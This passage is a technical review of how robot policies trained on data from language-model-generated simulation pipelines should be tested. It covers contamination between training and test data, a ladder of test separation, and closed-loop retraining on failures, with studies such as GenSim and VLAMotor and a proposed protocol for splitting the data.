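| Task templates | The same steps work in the same order |
| Scoring code | The policy learns whatever the check accepts, including its mistakes |
| Physics settings | A push that works only at one level of friction works again |
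| The language model's habits | The same wording, arrangements and kinds of goal keep coming back |

Shared scoring code is easy to miss because it is never an input to the policy. In EmbodiedStudio, generated checks decide which demonstrations enter the training data, and the same system's checks later score the policy. One of Zhao and Yang's training tasks was moving an apple into a bowl. Their replay study had found that the generated check for this task rejected some correct episodes. If a check accepts the apple in only part of the bowl, every demonstration in the training data will end with the apple there, the policy will learn to aim for that part, and the test won't reveal the mistake. This error does little harm, but a check that accepts wrong results would do more.

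A random split can put tasks in the test set that the policy has already practised, because the language model can generate duplicates. Wang and colleagues list two groups of three duplicate tasks from GenSim. If 80% of tasks are randomly assigned to training and 20% to testing, a group of three has a 48% chance (1 − 0.8³ − 0.2³) of being divided between them. With two such groups, the chance that at least one is divided is about 73%.

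### A ladder of separation

Tests can be ranked by how much they change. In this ladder, each rung keeps the changes from the rungs below it:

| Rung | What is new in the test | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Same scenes | Nothing | The policy can repeat what it practised |
| 1. New positions | Where the objects stand | It can find familiar objects and adjust its movements |
| 2. New objects | The object files | It can handle other objects of the kinds it knows |
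| 3. New tasks | The goals and task programs | It can do unpractised tasks of the kind this pipeline writes |
| 4. New generator | The prompts, language model, asset libraries and success checks | Its skill doesn't depend on one pipeline's habits |
| 5. New generator and engine | The physics and rendering as well | Its skill doesn't depend on one simulator |

Qin and colleagues measured the gap between the bottom two rungs. They used EmbodiedSmith to generate five tasks in a study and five in a kitchen, then made two training sets of 20 hours each. One had only fixed layouts. The other was half fixed and half randomised. They trained π0.5 and FastWAM, a policy from a different family of models, on each set:

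| Policy and training data | Success on the fixed layouts | Success on randomised layouts |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, fixed only | 61.2% | 7.2% |
| π0.5, mixed | 50.8% | 40.2% |
| FastWAM, fixed only | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| FastWAM, mixed | 20.4% | 10.2% |

A developer who saw only the first column would choose the wrong training data for both policies. Even the 40.2% is a rung 1 score, because the test used the same ten tasks, two rooms and randomiser as the training data. The randomiser also keeps objects apart and reserves space for the gripper, so the score doesn't measure how well the policy would work on a crowded table.

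EmbodiedStudio's fine-tuning experiment is at the same level but much smaller. Zhao and Yang trained one version of π0.5 to move the apple and another to build a two-level block structure, each on 30 successful simulated demonstrations from 30 layouts. They tested each version five times on a single new layout, with the same objects and scoring code. Fine-tuning raised the mean score, which includes partial credit, from 0 to 33.6 out of 100. Each version completed its task once, and the other four attempts averaged 15 points for the apple and 19 for the blocks.

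This shows that the recordings are usable as training data, which is what the researchers set out to verify, but it is very little evidence of how good the policies are. One success in five is consistent with a true success rate from about 1% to 72%, and that range applies only to the one layout. The original model may also have scored zero because it had never learned to control this simulated arm, in which case almost any competent demonstrations would have helped.

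GenSim's test of unseen tasks resembles rung 3, but the unseen tasks were related to tasks the policies had trained on. Policies trained on GPT-4's tasks scored around 40% on human-written tasks they had not practised. Wang and colleagues chose those test tasks by their distance in an embedding, which represents each task's code as a list of numbers so that similar programs are close together. They used the same embedding to pick related tasks for joint training, and they suggest that training on related tasks explains the result. The test tasks also came from the benchmark that supplied GPT-4's ten starting programs, so GPT-4 may have modelled training tasks on some of the test tasks.

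The reverse direction was much harder. Policies trained on all ten human-written tasks succeeded in less than 5% of attempts at GPT-4's tasks. Changing the source of the tasks can therefore affect success rates a lot, even when the simulator stays the same.

RoboLab's scores are close to the top of the ladder because its policies were trained on real recordings, whereas Genie Sim tested policies on the platform that supplied their training data. Both kinds of result are useful, but mixing them in one table would be misleading. For example, *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports results on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with changed cameras, lighting, layouts and so on, and lists models trained only on the original LIBERO separately from models trained on LIBERO-Plus's own training set.

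### Do newly generated objects prevent contamination?

Contamination means that test material was already in the training data. Pfaff and colleagues argue that SceneSmith avoids it by generating objects on demand, which allows a fair test on "truly unseen objects". The argument is right about object files, since no policy can have trained on a mug that SceneSmith newly generates for a test.

However, the argument doesn't cover everything in SceneSmith's scenes. Cabinets, drawers and other jointed objects come from ArtVIP, a ready-made library that EmbodiedStudio also searches first, so a policy trained in EmbodiedStudio could encounter the same cabinet in SceneSmith. SceneSmith creates the shapes of its static objects with SAM 3D, a model that turns pictures into 3D objects. EmbodiedSmith uses SAM 3D too. Two mugs from SAM 3D may have the same kinds of error, such as handles that are too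 thick, even though they are different files.

Using new objects also doesn't move a test to the upper rungs. If someone trained a policy on SceneSmith scenes and tested it on new SceneSmith scenes, the two sets would still share the way the agents place objects, the way the system estimates mass and friction, and the task prompts, so the result would belong on rung 2.

SceneSmith's test with 100 scenes doesn't settle whether one pipeline can supply both training and test data, because its pick-and-place program had no training scenes that could contaminate the results. A separate demonstration is more relevant. Pfaff and colleagues ran a policy that other researchers had trained, mainly on real robot data, before SceneSmith existed, and it moved an apple from a bowl to a cutting board in a SceneSmith scene. The policy's training data was therefore separate from the test scene, but this is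 a selected example, and they don't report how often the policy succeeded.

### Training on the failures

In a closed loop, a search finds a policy's failures, the pipeline turns them into training data, and new tests evaluate the retrained policy. *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (2026) argues that finding more failures yields more valuable data and tests that better distinguish between policies, which improve the next round. The idea is attractive because a policy learns little from demonstrations of what it already does well.

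In VLAMotor, the fullest example here, GPT-5-mini describes what went wrong in a failed episode and selects from 16 repair skills, such as finding the object again, changing the gripper's width or retrying the grasp. Ordinary software then calculates the movements. If the repaired attempt passes the simulator's success check, VLAMotor adds the recording to the original training data. Otherwise, the model gets feedback and tries again.

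Liao and colleagues report that the number of passes rose from 92 in 1,200 tests to 683 in 1,200, a gain of 49 percentage points. The two figures come from different tests, though. VLAMotor had selected the first set to make the original policies fail. The second set was new, and the paper doesn't report how the original policies would have done on it. For two of the three policies, the random tests from the earlier comparison provide a rough correction:

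| Policies | Original, selected tests | Original, random tests | Retrained, new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X and OpenVLA | 77 of 800 (9.6%) | 131 of 800 (16.4%) | 447 of 800 (55.9%) |
| π0.5 | 15 of 400 (3.8%) | Not tested | 236 of 400 (59.0%) |

If the new tests were about as hard as random ones, the gain for RT-1-X and OpenVLA was still large, at about 40 points instead of 46. Repeated attempts could also inflate the gain. The researchers gave the retrained policies five more attempts at each test they failed, and the paper doesn't specify whether a later pass counted. A policy that succeeds in 30% of attempts would pass at least once in six tries 88% of the time.

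None of the simulated tests came from an outside generator. But Liao and colleagues also built 80 new test scenes around a real arm to match the simulated ones. The original π0.5 failed in all 80, while the retrained version succeeded in 46, or 57.5%, close to its 59% in simulation. The improvement therefore carried over from the simulator to the real arm.

However, the experiment has no control trained on the same number of demonstrations from random scenes. π0.5 originally scored zero in 80, which suggests it was badly suited to this arm and camera, and training on random scenes might have fixed most of that. The result is good evidence that the simulated demonstrations transfer to a real robot, but much weaker evidence that choosing them from failures caused the improvement.

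EmbodiedSmith also has a loop, described in its title as "recursive self-improvement", but the loop improves the scenes and the scripted plans, not the policy. The loop works well for producing demonstrations. With feedback from execution, plans succeeded in 54% to 72% of trials, depending on which of four groups the tasks belonged to, compared with at most 4% in any group without feedback. Qin and colleagues didn't feed the trained policies' failures back into the loop, and they didn't test the policies in another generator's scenes or on a real robot.

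### Why a loop's own score can mislead

Suppose a policy fails in 20% of its real tasks. Situations that the generator can reproduce, such as cans lying on their sides, account for 8 percentage points. The other 12 come from situations it never produces, such as stiff drawers. A perfect loop would find and fix every failure in the first group, so its own tests would show no failures, but the policy would still fail in 12% of its real tasks.

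The loop would still have been worth running, since it removed two-fifths of the real failures and needed only some computing. But its final score would not measure robustness, because the score necessarily improves as the loop succeeds and can't show what the generator leaves out.

A loop can also train a policy to work around the simulator's faults. If a search keeps returning to a basket with a faulty wall that throws cans out, an agent may eventually learn to avoid the wall by lowering the can in a careful way that no real basket requires.

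More rounds of retraining may not fix the remaining failures. After VLAMotor's retraining, the policies still failed 517 tests. Liao and colleagues inspected these failures and attribute most of them to the models' architecture or training, citing problems such as jittery or erratic movement. If the retraining caused some of the jitter, another round could make it worse.

### A protocol for splitting the data

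None of this requires two separate pipelines from the start. Suppose a team has one pipeline with 40 kinds of task and 200 objects. The following steps would let it use the pipeline for both purposes:

1. Group near-duplicates before splitting anything. Compare what the tasks require instead of their names, so that every version of "put the coloured thing in the matching bowl" is in one group. Group objects by source file and shape.
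2. Reserve 10 kinds of task and 50 objects for the final test, keeping each group whole. Train on the other 30 and 150. Combining the two splits gives four tests, and the team should report their scores separately:

| | 150 training objects | 50 reserved objects |
|---|---|---|
| 30 training tasks | New positions only | New objects |
| 10 reserved tasks | New tasks | New tasks and objects |

3. Let the loop search for failures, retrain and choose between versions using only the training tasks and objects. If 20 equally good versions each had a true success rate of 60%, the best of them would score about 69% on 100 scenes by luck (assuming independent results). The team should therefore pick a version before running the final test.
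4. Have a different language model, or a person, write the success checks for the final test, and measure their errors on labelled episodes. The checks that selected the demonstrations shouldn't also decide the result.
5. Add scenes from a second generator that uses another language model and physics engine. Compare the asset lists first, since both may draw on ArtVIP. Then confirm again that the scenes are solvable. *La-JEPA* (2026) notes that in newer versions of MuJoCo, a bowl in one LIBERO task no longer stays on the dish beneath it when the scene resets. A policy could fail that task because of a software update.
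6. Run the original policy, the retrained one and a control on the same scenes. The control should train on an equal number of demonstrations from randomly chosen scenes. This comparison separates the benefit of targeting failures from the benefit of having more data.
7. Once a failure from the final test has been used for training, retire its whole group from the test. Moving the can 5 centimetres doesn't make it a new scene in any useful sense.
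8. Run a few dozen trials on a real robot, including some with objects and tasks that the loop never used.

Reserving tasks for testing is probably the biggest sacrifice, because the team can't train on a quarter of its task variety. Ten tasks are also a small sample. Running 1,000 layouts of each would measure performance on those ten very precisely, but it would hardly improve the estimate of performance on a new task.
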